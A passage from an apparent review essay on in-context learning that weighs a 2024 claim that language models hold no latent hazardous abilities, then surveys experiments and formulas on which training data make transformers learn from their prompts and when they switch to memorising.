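This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. If ten of the 22 tasks are easy and twelve are hard, any two competent models will tend to solve the same ten, even if they use different mechanisms. People who can reason sometimes invent facts, need carefully worded prompts and reach correct answers through contradictory steps, which weakens Lu and colleagues' other argument that a model with real reasoning abilities wouldn't do these things.

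Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, who also worked on the earlier paper, later ran a better test in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained some of these models to write their own examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples. On the six BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that base models couldn't solve with examples.

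That is decent evidence that ordinary instruction tuning added little new ability to models of this size. It doesn't show that a tuned model processes an instruction the way a base model processes examples. The two versions had the same pretraining, so their scores would probably be correlated even if they worked differently.

Researchers have to look inside the network to see whether the mechanism is the same. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) presented about 50 simple tasks in two ways, through examples and through instructions. For example, one prompt might list countries with their capitals, while another might tell the model to name a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers. They combined the heads' average outputs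 into a "function vector", a list of numbers that makes the model perform the task when added to its internal state.

If instructions worked through implicit examples, the same heads should matter for both kinds of prompt. The two kinds shared only 7 of the 20 heads in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Even 4 is more than chance would predict, because two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would usually have none in common. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms partly overlap, and that post-training seems to add another way of working out the task. They acknowledge that a different method might find a common representation that theirs missed. But the evidence so far favours a looser version of Lu and colleagues' idea, in which instructions reuse some of the mechanisms for examples.

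### The argument that there is no hidden danger

Lu and colleagues wrote in their summary that "these models can be deployed without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities", and they also ruled out an existential threat. The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), saying that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". But she added that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all", and recommended that researchers focus on other risks, such as fake news.

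The argument is roughly that models can't reason without examples or instructions, so their apparent reasoning must be in-context learning, which only does what the user asks for. The conclusion is that models have no hidden dangerous abilities and that making them larger is unlikely to change this.

The premise is weakly supported, because 22 benchmark tasks are a small sample of what a model might do, and failing with one prompt is little evidence that it would fail with others. Even if every apparent reasoning ability is in-context learning, that would explain where an ability comes from but would not limit how strong it could be, just as a chemist who learned a dangerous synthesis from a textbook can still carry it out.

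In-context learning also has no fixed list of tasks. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, gave a base version of Llama 3 the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answered 12. It had to infer that the rule was to add the numbers and then add one. A developer can't list all the rules that users might put in a prompt, so an ability that depends on the prompt may go unnoticed until somebody tries the right prompt.

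The claim about control has a similar problem. If the model follows the prompt, a user with bad intentions can ask for something harmful. Lu and colleagues accept that people can misuse models, but they treat misuse as separate from hidden abilities, even though the same ability could be involved in both. The guidance can also come from the model itself. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained models to write their own examples, and a model working on a long task reads its own earlier output.

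The theory also doesn't make abilities predictable. Bonial and colleagues attribute emergent abilities to in-context learning, which they say becomes more powerful as models grow, until it reaches a critical point where it can solve a particular task. Forecasters still have to predict that point for each task, which is the same problem they had before.

### The authors' best answer

Bonial and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, updated their paper in October 2026. It is the best reply to the objection that in-context learning might be general. They argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt selects which patterns to use. On this view, a model can explain a familiar idea and recognise new cases of it. But unlike a linguist, it can't work out an unfamiliar language's parts of speech without being told how the words fall into classes.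 A user who provides examples has already done the important generalising.

They support this with evidence that in-context learning depends on familiar material. Models can continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, but do so less well when those tokens were rare in the training data. Models are also worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10.

These results show that in-context learning is not a perfectly general procedure. But people are also worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, and the models still beat chance. The Llama 3 example also counts against the claim that the user does the generalising, because the user gave only the sums and the model had to find the rule. Some of the other evidence is old. For instance, the best models scored 0.4 on a test of recognising social blunders, compared with an average of 0.82 for children aged 9 to 11, but those models were versions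 of Flan-T5 in a 2023 study.

To their credit, Bonial and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete if a model can still apply its knowledge to new problems after researchers have changed the prompt to rule out help from familiar patterns. In practice, it's hard to be sure that nothing in a web-sized training set helped. They also limit their claims to text-only models and exclude agents and models with tools, because feedback and outside computation can greatly change what a system can do. The 2024 safety conclusion had no such limit, and many of the systems people worry about are agents.

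### Models that work from a bare question

Newer models depend much less on examples. Cheng and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step through two sets of mathematics problems. After they corrected the scoring, examples still helped older models such as Llama 2 7B, but Qwen2.5 models generally did as well or better without them. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did little harm to the largest Qwen2.5 model's performance, which suggests that it mostly ignored the examples.

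A defender of implicit in-context learning could reply that a tuned model no longer needs real examples because it has learned to supply the equivalent. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because success with examples and success without them would both count as in-context learning.

Reinforcement learning has changed models more than instruction tuning did. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers rewarded a base model for correct final answers and for using a set format, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The developers advise users of the finished model, R1, to describe the problem without examples, because examples consistently made its answers worse.

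This doesn't cleanly refute the 2023 experiments, because DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to do mathematics, and the pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, including answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" that reinforcement learning can bring out. If so, a base model's poor score without examples is a bad predictor of what it could do after further training.

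By 2026, the problems were much harder. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results on further open problems from an internal version of the company's Astra model, at a total cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens. Because these problems were open, nobody could have put their solutions in the prompt as examples.

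Prompts still matter for work like this. Scientific American reports that the prompt behind one OpenAI proof was full of odd tricks for coaxing the model, and that the proof combined methods humans had already tried. Bonial and colleagues could fairly call that extrapolation from training data. But if extrapolation can solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades, that label gives little reassurance about safety. The University of Bath predicted that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", but later models did gain them, even if reinforcement learning contributed more than size.

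### Separating the model from the prompt

Lu and colleagues' point about experimental design holds up much better. A researcher who claims an ability appears with model size should test base and tuned models, with and without examples in the prompt, and mark all the answers the same way. If performance jumps only with examples, size may have improved the model's use of examples. If it jumps only after tuning, the tuning data may be responsible. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that their tuned models did best on tasks from the tuning data, less well on related tasks and worst on unfamiliar ones.

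Bonial and colleagues add useful checks, such as rewording the prompt, renaming the people in a story, or making a small change that reverses the correct answer. If scores vary a lot between versions, the model may be relying on familiar wording. A safety test, by contrast, has to measure what a model can do with the most effective prompt, so a score without examples could be far too low.

Base models are also becoming less useful as a comparison. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question they were given without a template, though not always correctly. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that these models followed instructions well and sometimes checked their own work before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining data may already contain instruction-like material, so researchers can no longer rule out the effects of instruction-like training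 by testing a base model.

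## Handwritten characters: which training data produce in-context learning

A web-sized training set is too large and varied for anyone to tell which parts of it caused a model to learn from its prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, instead trained small transformers on data they had built themselves, so they could change one property of the data at a time and see whether in-context learning appeared.

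They chose properties that language has and ordinary machine-learning datasets lack. A word such as "glacier" is rare overall, but a text that uses it once will probably use it again soon. Language has a huge number of such words, and many words have several meanings. In a typical set of labelled photographs, by contrast, each category appears about equally often, in random order and always with the same label.

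### The sequences and the two tests

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Chan and colleagues labeled each character with a number. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. The model had 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters.

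In most experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. If the query's character was also among the eight examples, the model could instead find it there and copy its label. Both methods gave the same answer, so training accuracy couldn't show which one a model used.

To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the model four drawings of each of two characters it had never seen, randomly labelling one character 0 and the other 1 so that memorised labels were no help. They compared only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples. Guessing on this test would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

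This is a narrow kind of in-context learning, since the model only has to find a matching character and copy its label. But the characters are new and the labels are arbitrary, so it is closer to task learning than to task recognition.

### Clusters, rare classes and changing meanings

Data are bursty when related items appear in clusters. In a bursty training sequence, the query's character and one other character each appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could not succeed by always giving the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew all the characters at random. As they raised the share of bursty sequences, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse.

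They then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning improved again, and in-weights learning declined. Fewer chances to memorise each character can't fully explain the decline, because the model with 1,600 characters learned their labels more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. Rotating and flipping the images gave 12,800 classes and strengthened in-context learning further. (Some characters look the same when rotated or flipped, so a few images effectively had several labels, which may have contributed.)

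Chan and colleagues also tested labels that changed between sequences. They gave each character several possible labels, picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within an article. The more labels a character had, the stronger in-context learning became. The model could no longer rely on a memorised label, which was often wrong, but a matching example in the prompt always gave the right one.

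In-context learning generally grew stronger as the images within a class became more varied, which surprised the researchers. The training data ranged from identical images of each character to drawings of it by all 20 people. Varied drawings are harder to match, but they are also harder to memorise, and the effect on memorising was larger.

The data that produced in-context learning in transformers did not produce it in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of similar size and tried 15 combinations of training settings for each version, but none beat chance on the in-context test.

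### Zipfian data

In all these transformer experiments, gains in in-context learning came at the expense of in-weights learning. Language models clearly have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that the uneven frequency of words was the reason. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of an item depends on its rank x, where the most common item has rank 1:

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

The exponent α sets how uneven the distribution is. When α is 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the most common one, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. Word frequencies in many languages have an exponent of about 1. With the 12,800 classes that Chan and colleagues used, the formula gives these shares:

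| Exponent α | Most common class | Ten most common classes | What the model mainly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | To use the context |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | To use the context and to memorise common classes |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | To memorise common classes |

At an exponent of 1, a few classes appear often enough for the model to memorise, while thousands of others are too rare to memorise, so training also favours using the context.

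The model had both abilities only in a limited sense. It remembered the ten most common classes but was at chance on the rest. It could use the context to choose between the two labels in the prompt, 0 and 1, but this test ignored all other outputs. When Chan and colleagues counted every possible output, the model did less well, because it often gave a label that wasn't in the prompt.

### In-context learning that fades

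Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for about 50 million steps in the setting that had looked best for in-context learning. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked, and then in-context learning gradually disappeared while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

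Every training sequence here was bursty, so the model could have kept copying labels from the context and still answered correctly. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade in models trained on fewer bursty sequences, but that fading is easy to explain because the context was sometimes useless.

Making the model deeper didn't consistently help, but having more classes slowed the decline. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images and found that 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipfian exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while at an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the decline altogether, but it left the model with little or no in-weights learning.

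These models saw the same 32,000 images over and over. In 50 million steps, each image would be the query more than 1,500 times on average, even if a step contained only one sequence. Large language models usually see most of their text far fewer times, and Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of one showing this fading. But they did find the fading when they replaced the drawings with word representations from the LLaMA models, so it isn't limited to images.

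### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model learns to use the context at all if it ends up not using it. They studied a transformer with only two attention layers, trained on sequences of two examples and a query.

The researchers found that, by the end of training, the model had memorised which label went with which character but could use that knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model barely beat chance. If the label was there but attached to the wrong image, the model still picked it almost every time. When the researchers swapped the labels of two familiar characters in the prompt, the model followed the swapped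 labels early in training but later went back to the ones it had memorised.

Both strategies use the second layer to find the right label and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows, whereas in the later strategy each token mostly attends to itself. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, all but the very earliest behaved much as before, so the change of strategy took place almost entirely in the first layer.

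The shared layer also helps in-context learning get started. The researchers trained a model on sequences with reshuffled labels, which made memorising useless, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it the trained second layer and output weights from the ordinary run, it learned quickly. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when the model could also solve the task by memorising.

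They summarise this mixture of cooperation and competition in a small mathematical model, which in simplified notation is:

loss = (C + μ) × W + λ‖a‖²‖d‖²

C is the error of the in-context strategy and W is the error of its rival. Both depend on shared numbers that represent the second layer. The vector a belongs only to the in-context strategy and d only to the rival, and the last term penalises having both. Since a is shorter than d, the in-context strategy develops first. If μ is above zero, that strategy leaves some loss even when perfect, while a perfect rival leaves none, so further training slowly replaces it with the rival. If μ is zero, both strategies are equally good in the end, and the one that developed first stays.

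This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In-context learning was probably at a disadvantage because the model had to match the query to a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers made the relevant example an exact copy of the query, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer models, although in the comparison runs it faded so slowly that it had not fully disappeared either.

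### Why the ability appears abruptly

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplified the task further by replacing the drawings with lists of random numbers. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. This network reproduced the effects of burstiness, number of classes, variation within a class and Zipfian frequencies, so those effects don't depend on handwriting or on a 12-layer model.

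There were 32 possible labels, with eight examples in each sequence. The network first learned, slowly, to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random, which raised accuracy from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then rose sharply to almost 100% as an induction head formed.

Reddy traces the jump to three steps. The first layer has to connect each label to its item, the second has to find the label that matches the query, and the classifier has to turn the result into an answer. Improving one step helps little until the others work, so the loss is almost flat at first and then drops sharply. Training gets past the flat part when the model picks labels at random from the prompt, because this teaches the classifier to read labels from the context.

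To check this, Reddy put every possible label in every prompt, so that picking a label from the prompt at random no longer improved accuracy. A simplified version of the network then learned the task with only two of six random seeds. With the other four, it settled on a worse solution. Zhao and colleagues found similar splits between seeds in their addition and counting tasks, but the split in Reddy's experiment has an explanation.

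In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's simulations. He suggests that larger networks trained on a finite set of images may slowly memorise those images. He also proposes that the two kinds of learning might develop independently until one has removed most of the loss, after which the other stops improving. The layer transplants in the 2025 experiments are evidence against full independence, at least in that network.

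### Photographs, brain signals and text

Omniglot's characters are simple black-and-white drawings. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) tried bursty sequences on three harder collections: CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which contain photographs of objects, and DTD, which contains textures. In-context learning did not appear until they replaced the three relevant examples in each bursty sequence with exact copies of the query image. It then appeared strongly in all three collections, and the models could classify images from new categories. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough.

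Bratulić and colleagues give an explanation similar to Reddy's. Matching images and connecting them to labels each help a model only once it can do the other. Exact copies make matching trivial, so the model can learn to connect images to labels first.

Copying the query into its own prompt makes matching easy while the rest of the dataset stays varied and hard to memorise. This is consistent with the finding that varied drawings help. When Chan and colleagues removed variation, they made every image of a character identical across the whole dataset, which made both matching and memorising easy.

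Making the training data harder to memorise seems, by itself, to encourage in-context learning. With only 200 Omniglot characters, Bratulić and colleagues saw no in-context learning until they randomly changed the query's label in 20% of sequences and gave any matching examples in the context the same new label. They argue that having many rare classes helps because those are also hard to memorise. When the image encoder already recognised images well, the model quickly learned the categories and never learned to use the context.

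The results were weaker for electrical recordings of the brain, where the task was to tell which movement a person was imagining. On three datasets the model hadn't trained on, burstiness alone gave 33% to 34% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Adding exact copies and changed labels raised this to 38%, 40% and 48%.

Ordinary text contains many exact repeats. Bratulić and colleagues counted them in Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, and found that even strings of 20 tokens recur within stretches of 2,048 tokens. Repetition rates differed substantially between the collections. These counts show only that text contains repeats. Removing the repeats and retraining would be a stronger test of whether they produce in-context learning.

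Developers can also add repetition on purpose. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) studies linear attention, a variant of the usual attention mechanism that needs less compute. It reports that training a model on copying improved its retrieval from context but damaged its language modelling when copying replaced the normal objective. The researchers therefore trained on ordinary text in which they had copied sentences to later positions.

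Too much repetition can do harm in fine-tuning too. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and command parsing, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gradually lost the ability to use a closely related example, and when given one, they generally did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models trained with only the most similar examples learned less of the task in their weights and became more likely to copy an answer that belonged to a different input.

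The best training mix combined prompts with unrelated examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among unrelated ones. With this contrast, a model does better in training if it checks whether an example is relevant before using it. Malu and colleagues measured blind copying with deliberately mismatched examples, so their scores don't measure how often it would happen in normal use. They also didn't test long answers or difficult reasoning.

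### What a dataset can tell a forecaster

Before training starts, a forecaster could use software to measure several of these properties, including how often rare items recur within one context window, how many of the repeats are exact, and how steeply frequency falls with rank. It is harder to measure how often an item changes meaning between documents, or how easily a model could memorise the answers. A bursty dataset with many rare items is much more likely to produce in-context learning than one with evenly distributed, unrepeated items and fixed labels, but a forecaster can't tell from these measurements how accurate the model will be or when the ability will appear.

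*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) gives a formula for timing on one artificial task. The prompt lists pairs of tokens, and the model has to recall the partner of one of them. The time before the ability emerged closely followed

T = 0.55 × V^0.79 × P^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling V multiplies the waiting time by about 1.7, and doubling P multiplies it by about 4.8. So a large vocabulary, which favours in-context learning when memorising is the alternative, can also delay it. Nobody should expect the same constants to hold for a language model trained on web text.

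A forecast also has to specify the model. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the Omniglot task and found that 12-layer transformers were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than 4-layer ones trained under the same conditions. Enlarging the part of the network that encodes images almost eliminated in-context learning. The researchers then built a network that processes the examples and the query separately, and it kept both abilities under conditions where ordinary transformers lost one.

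Favourable data also don't guarantee that the ability will last. Bratulić and colleagues saw in-context learning fade in a small three-layer model even with exact copies in the training sequences. Developers who need the ability have to test for it at later checkpoints and again after fine-tuning. The test has to use new items or swapped labels, because a model that has stopped learning from its prompt can still answer correctly on familiar material.

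## Mixtures of simple tasks: predicting when a model stops memorising

The experiments with handwritten characters identified properties of data that favour in-context learning, but they gave no way to calculate how many classes a model needs before it starts to use its prompt. Researchers have come closer to such a calculation with even simpler data. If every training sequence comes from a known list of sources, they can calculate the best possible predictions for a learner that has memorised the list and for one that relies on the prompt alone, then check which a trained model resembles.

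### Working out where a prompt came from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents keep to a theme. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography can predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden theme a concept. If a prompt lists several famous people with their nationalities, the model can infer the concept that the examples share and use it to complete the last one:

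p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's frequency in training multiplied by the probability that the concept would produce this prompt.

Suppose half of the training documents come from source A and half from source B. Source A produces "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while source B produces "red" 40% of the time and "blue" 60%. The prompt is "red, red, blue".

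| Tokens so far | Probability of source A | Predicted chance of "red" next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| red | 67% | 67% |
| red, red | 80% | 72% |
| red, red, blue | 57% | 63% |

After two reds, source A has a score of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and source B has 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so A's probability is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.08), or 80%. The chance of another red is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

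Real prompts differ from training documents because a list of examples jumps abruptly from one person to the next. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the predictions still become as accurate as possible if the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept was part of it.

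Small transformers trained on an artificial dataset with five concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens learned from their prompts. They did not learn from them when the training data had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept missing from the training data. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this kind of learning is task recognition.

The experiment also gives an early warning about using loss to forecast in-context learning. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and 85% accuracy on prompts. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but 96% accuracy. (In Chan and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks had failed completely, so the better architecture depends on the data.)

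### A threshold in linear regression

If models only chose among concepts from training, they could never learn a new task from a prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and each input x was another list of eight numbers. The answer y came from multiplying the matching numbers in w and x, adding the results (w·x), and then adding random noise. The model saw up to 16 inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer for the next input.

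The researchers fixed the number of training tasks, which is the task diversity D, and generated new inputs and noise for every sequence. They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The first knows only the D training tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ qᵢ wᵢ, where qᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, i indexes the training tasks and j indexes the examples in the prompt. Tasks that fit the examples better get more weight. This predictor gives the lowest possible training loss.

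The second is ridge regression, which allows for any w drawn from a bell curve:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is one example input, y lists the corresponding answers, and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence.

For example, suppose w is a single number, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, and the new task is w = 5. The prompt has one example, x = 2 and y = 10. With the study's noise variance of 0.25, the first predictor estimates 3, the nearest training task, and more examples won't bring it closer to 5. Ridge regression estimates 20 / 4.25, or about 4.7, and gets closer to 5 with more examples.

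With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵).

They found the threshold by training on more sequences without adding tasks. Just below it, the extra training made the model less like ridge regression, as expected if more training on the same tasks favours memorising. Above it, the extra training made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

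For a fixed amount of training, the change from one predictor to the other was gradual as D increased. The change became steeper with more training, and Raventós and colleagues expect it to be truly sharp only in the limit of unlimited training. A forecaster who looked at briefly trained models would therefore see a smooth curve.

The threshold depends on the task and the model. It rose from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶ as the number of dimensions went from 8 to 16 to 32, a modest increase given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger model did not change its threshold.

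The transformer beat a predictor that knew a blurred version of each training task, even though the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the model was not just memorising the training tasks imprecisely.

### Mixtures of Markov chains

Regression examples are independent of each other, whereas each word in language depends on earlier ones. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next state depends only on the current one. With ten states, a chain is defined by a ten-by-ten table of probabilities.

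Four simple algorithms accounted for the models' predictions. An algorithm could count either single states or transitions between neighbouring states. It could then use the counts to find the most similar training chains, or predict from them directly. The direct method with transitions works best on new chains, and its formula is

p(j after i) = (1 + times j followed i) / (10 + times i occurred)

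The researchers shuffled the prompt to identify which algorithm a model was using. Shuffling destroys the transitions between states but keeps the frequency of each state. They also checked whether the model's predictions for a new chain were suspiciously close to the chains it had trained on.

Error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 training chains. In a model four times as wide, the best direct method appeared only at 1,024 chains. Park and colleagues suggest that a wider model has more room to memorise, so it memorises over a larger range. When they reduced the number of states to two, each chain was so simple that even 2,048 of them weren't enough for direct counting of transitions to become the dominant method.

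They also found a way to predict the model's performance on new chains without testing it on any. They expressed the model's predictions on its training chains as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, then calculated how well that average would perform on new chains. The calculation reproduced both sudden improvements and later declines, some of which barely showed in the training loss. This is valuable for forecasting, but it depends on having the right list of algorithms beforehand.

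*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) looked for these algorithms inside the network by removing internal connections one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The method that counts transitions directly used an induction head. The best memorising method used a different circuit, which combined evidence from the whole prompt into a summary of the chain and used that summary in later layers to adjust the predictions.

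The researchers found evidence for two thresholds with different causes. The lower one depends on which circuit forms first during training. The circuit that counts transitions takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but the memorising circuit forms sooner when there are few enough chains. Above the upper threshold, the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains reliably.

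Between the thresholds, the model generalises for a while and then memorises, much like the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. The time it spends generalising grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is the upper threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ makes generalisation last about four times as long.

### Trading fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the balance between memorising and generalising without looking at the weights. They used regression, a classification task, and sequences of balls drawn from urns, which work like the "red" and "blue" sources above. For each task they defined a memorising predictor M, which knows the training tasks, and a generalising predictor G, which knows only the distribution that the tasks came from. The model's output is then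 a mixture:

prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γ S^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

In this slightly simplified notation, η is the log-odds in favour of memorising and S is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower M's loss is than G's on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex M is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with ordinary file compressors. M must store every task, so its compressed size grows with D. The fitted constants α and γ set how fast evidence builds up during training. The third constant, β, is an exponent on the compressed sizes inside ΔC and sets how heavily complexity counts.

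Suppose ΔC is 6 and the first term has reached 3. Then η is −3 and memorising has a weight of 5%. When the first term reaches 9, η is 3 and the weight is 95%. If α were 0.5, tripling the first term in this way would take nine times as many steps. The simpler predictor therefore dominates early in training, and the memorising predictor dominates later because it fits the data better.

The equation also gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

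S* = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks makes memorising more complex and also reduces its advantage in loss, so the wait grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and then predicted the outputs of others. They repeated this in 72 settings with different model widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. On average, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the regression models' outputs. The predictions also matched the classification models' outputs 92% of the time and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn models' outputs. The fitted penalty on complexity was smaller in wider models, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that wider models memorise more.

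These results are excellent for a method with only three constants, but it needs several training runs on the same kind of task before it can predict others. The researchers also had to supply both candidate predictors, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. The equation underestimated the longest waiting times they observed.

### Calculating the switch before training

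Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the switch for the urn task from the properties of the data alone, with no constants to fit. They describe the task as a model of documents about different topics, with four quantities:

- K is the number of words in the vocabulary.
- D is the number of topics. Each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the K words, chosen at random.
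- T is the number of tokens in a document. All of them come from one topic, in random order.
- N is the number of training documents.

The specialised predictor knows all D topics and works out which one the document belongs to, as in the two-source example. The in-context predictor counts words and adds one to each count:

p(word) = (times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K)

where t is the number of tokens so far. After "red, red, blue", with a vocabulary of two words, this gives "red" a 60% chance. Now suppose a new source produces nothing but "blue". After 18 tokens the in-context predictor gives "blue" a 95% chance, whereas a predictor that knows only sources A and B can never go above 60%. On familiar topics the specialised predictor is better, because recognising one of D known topics takes only about ln D tokens.

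A model has to learn either predictor from limited data. By a standard result in statistics, the extra loss from estimating a rule is about the number of adjustable parameters divided by twice the number of observations. The in-context rule uses a K × K table that relates the count of each word to the probability of each word, and the training data contain NT tokens, so the extra loss is about K²/(2NT).

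The rule is worth learning once this penalty is smaller than G, the average reduction in loss per token from using the context instead of giving every word an equal chance. (This G is a number, unrelated to Wurgaft and colleagues' predictor of the same name.) Setting the two equal gives the number of documents at which in-context prediction should appear:

N = K² / (2TG)

The specialised predictor has to learn about DK probabilities, so its penalty is DK/(2NT). It becomes competitive when the number of training tokens passes the number of probabilities, which happens near

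N = DK / T

With K = 32 and T = 128, the exact formula for G gives about 0.23. The in-context rule should then appear at 1,024 / (2 × 128 × 0.23), or about 17 documents, whatever the number of topics. The specialised predictor's starting point depends on D:

| Topics (D) | In-context prediction appears | Specialised prediction takes over | Expected result |
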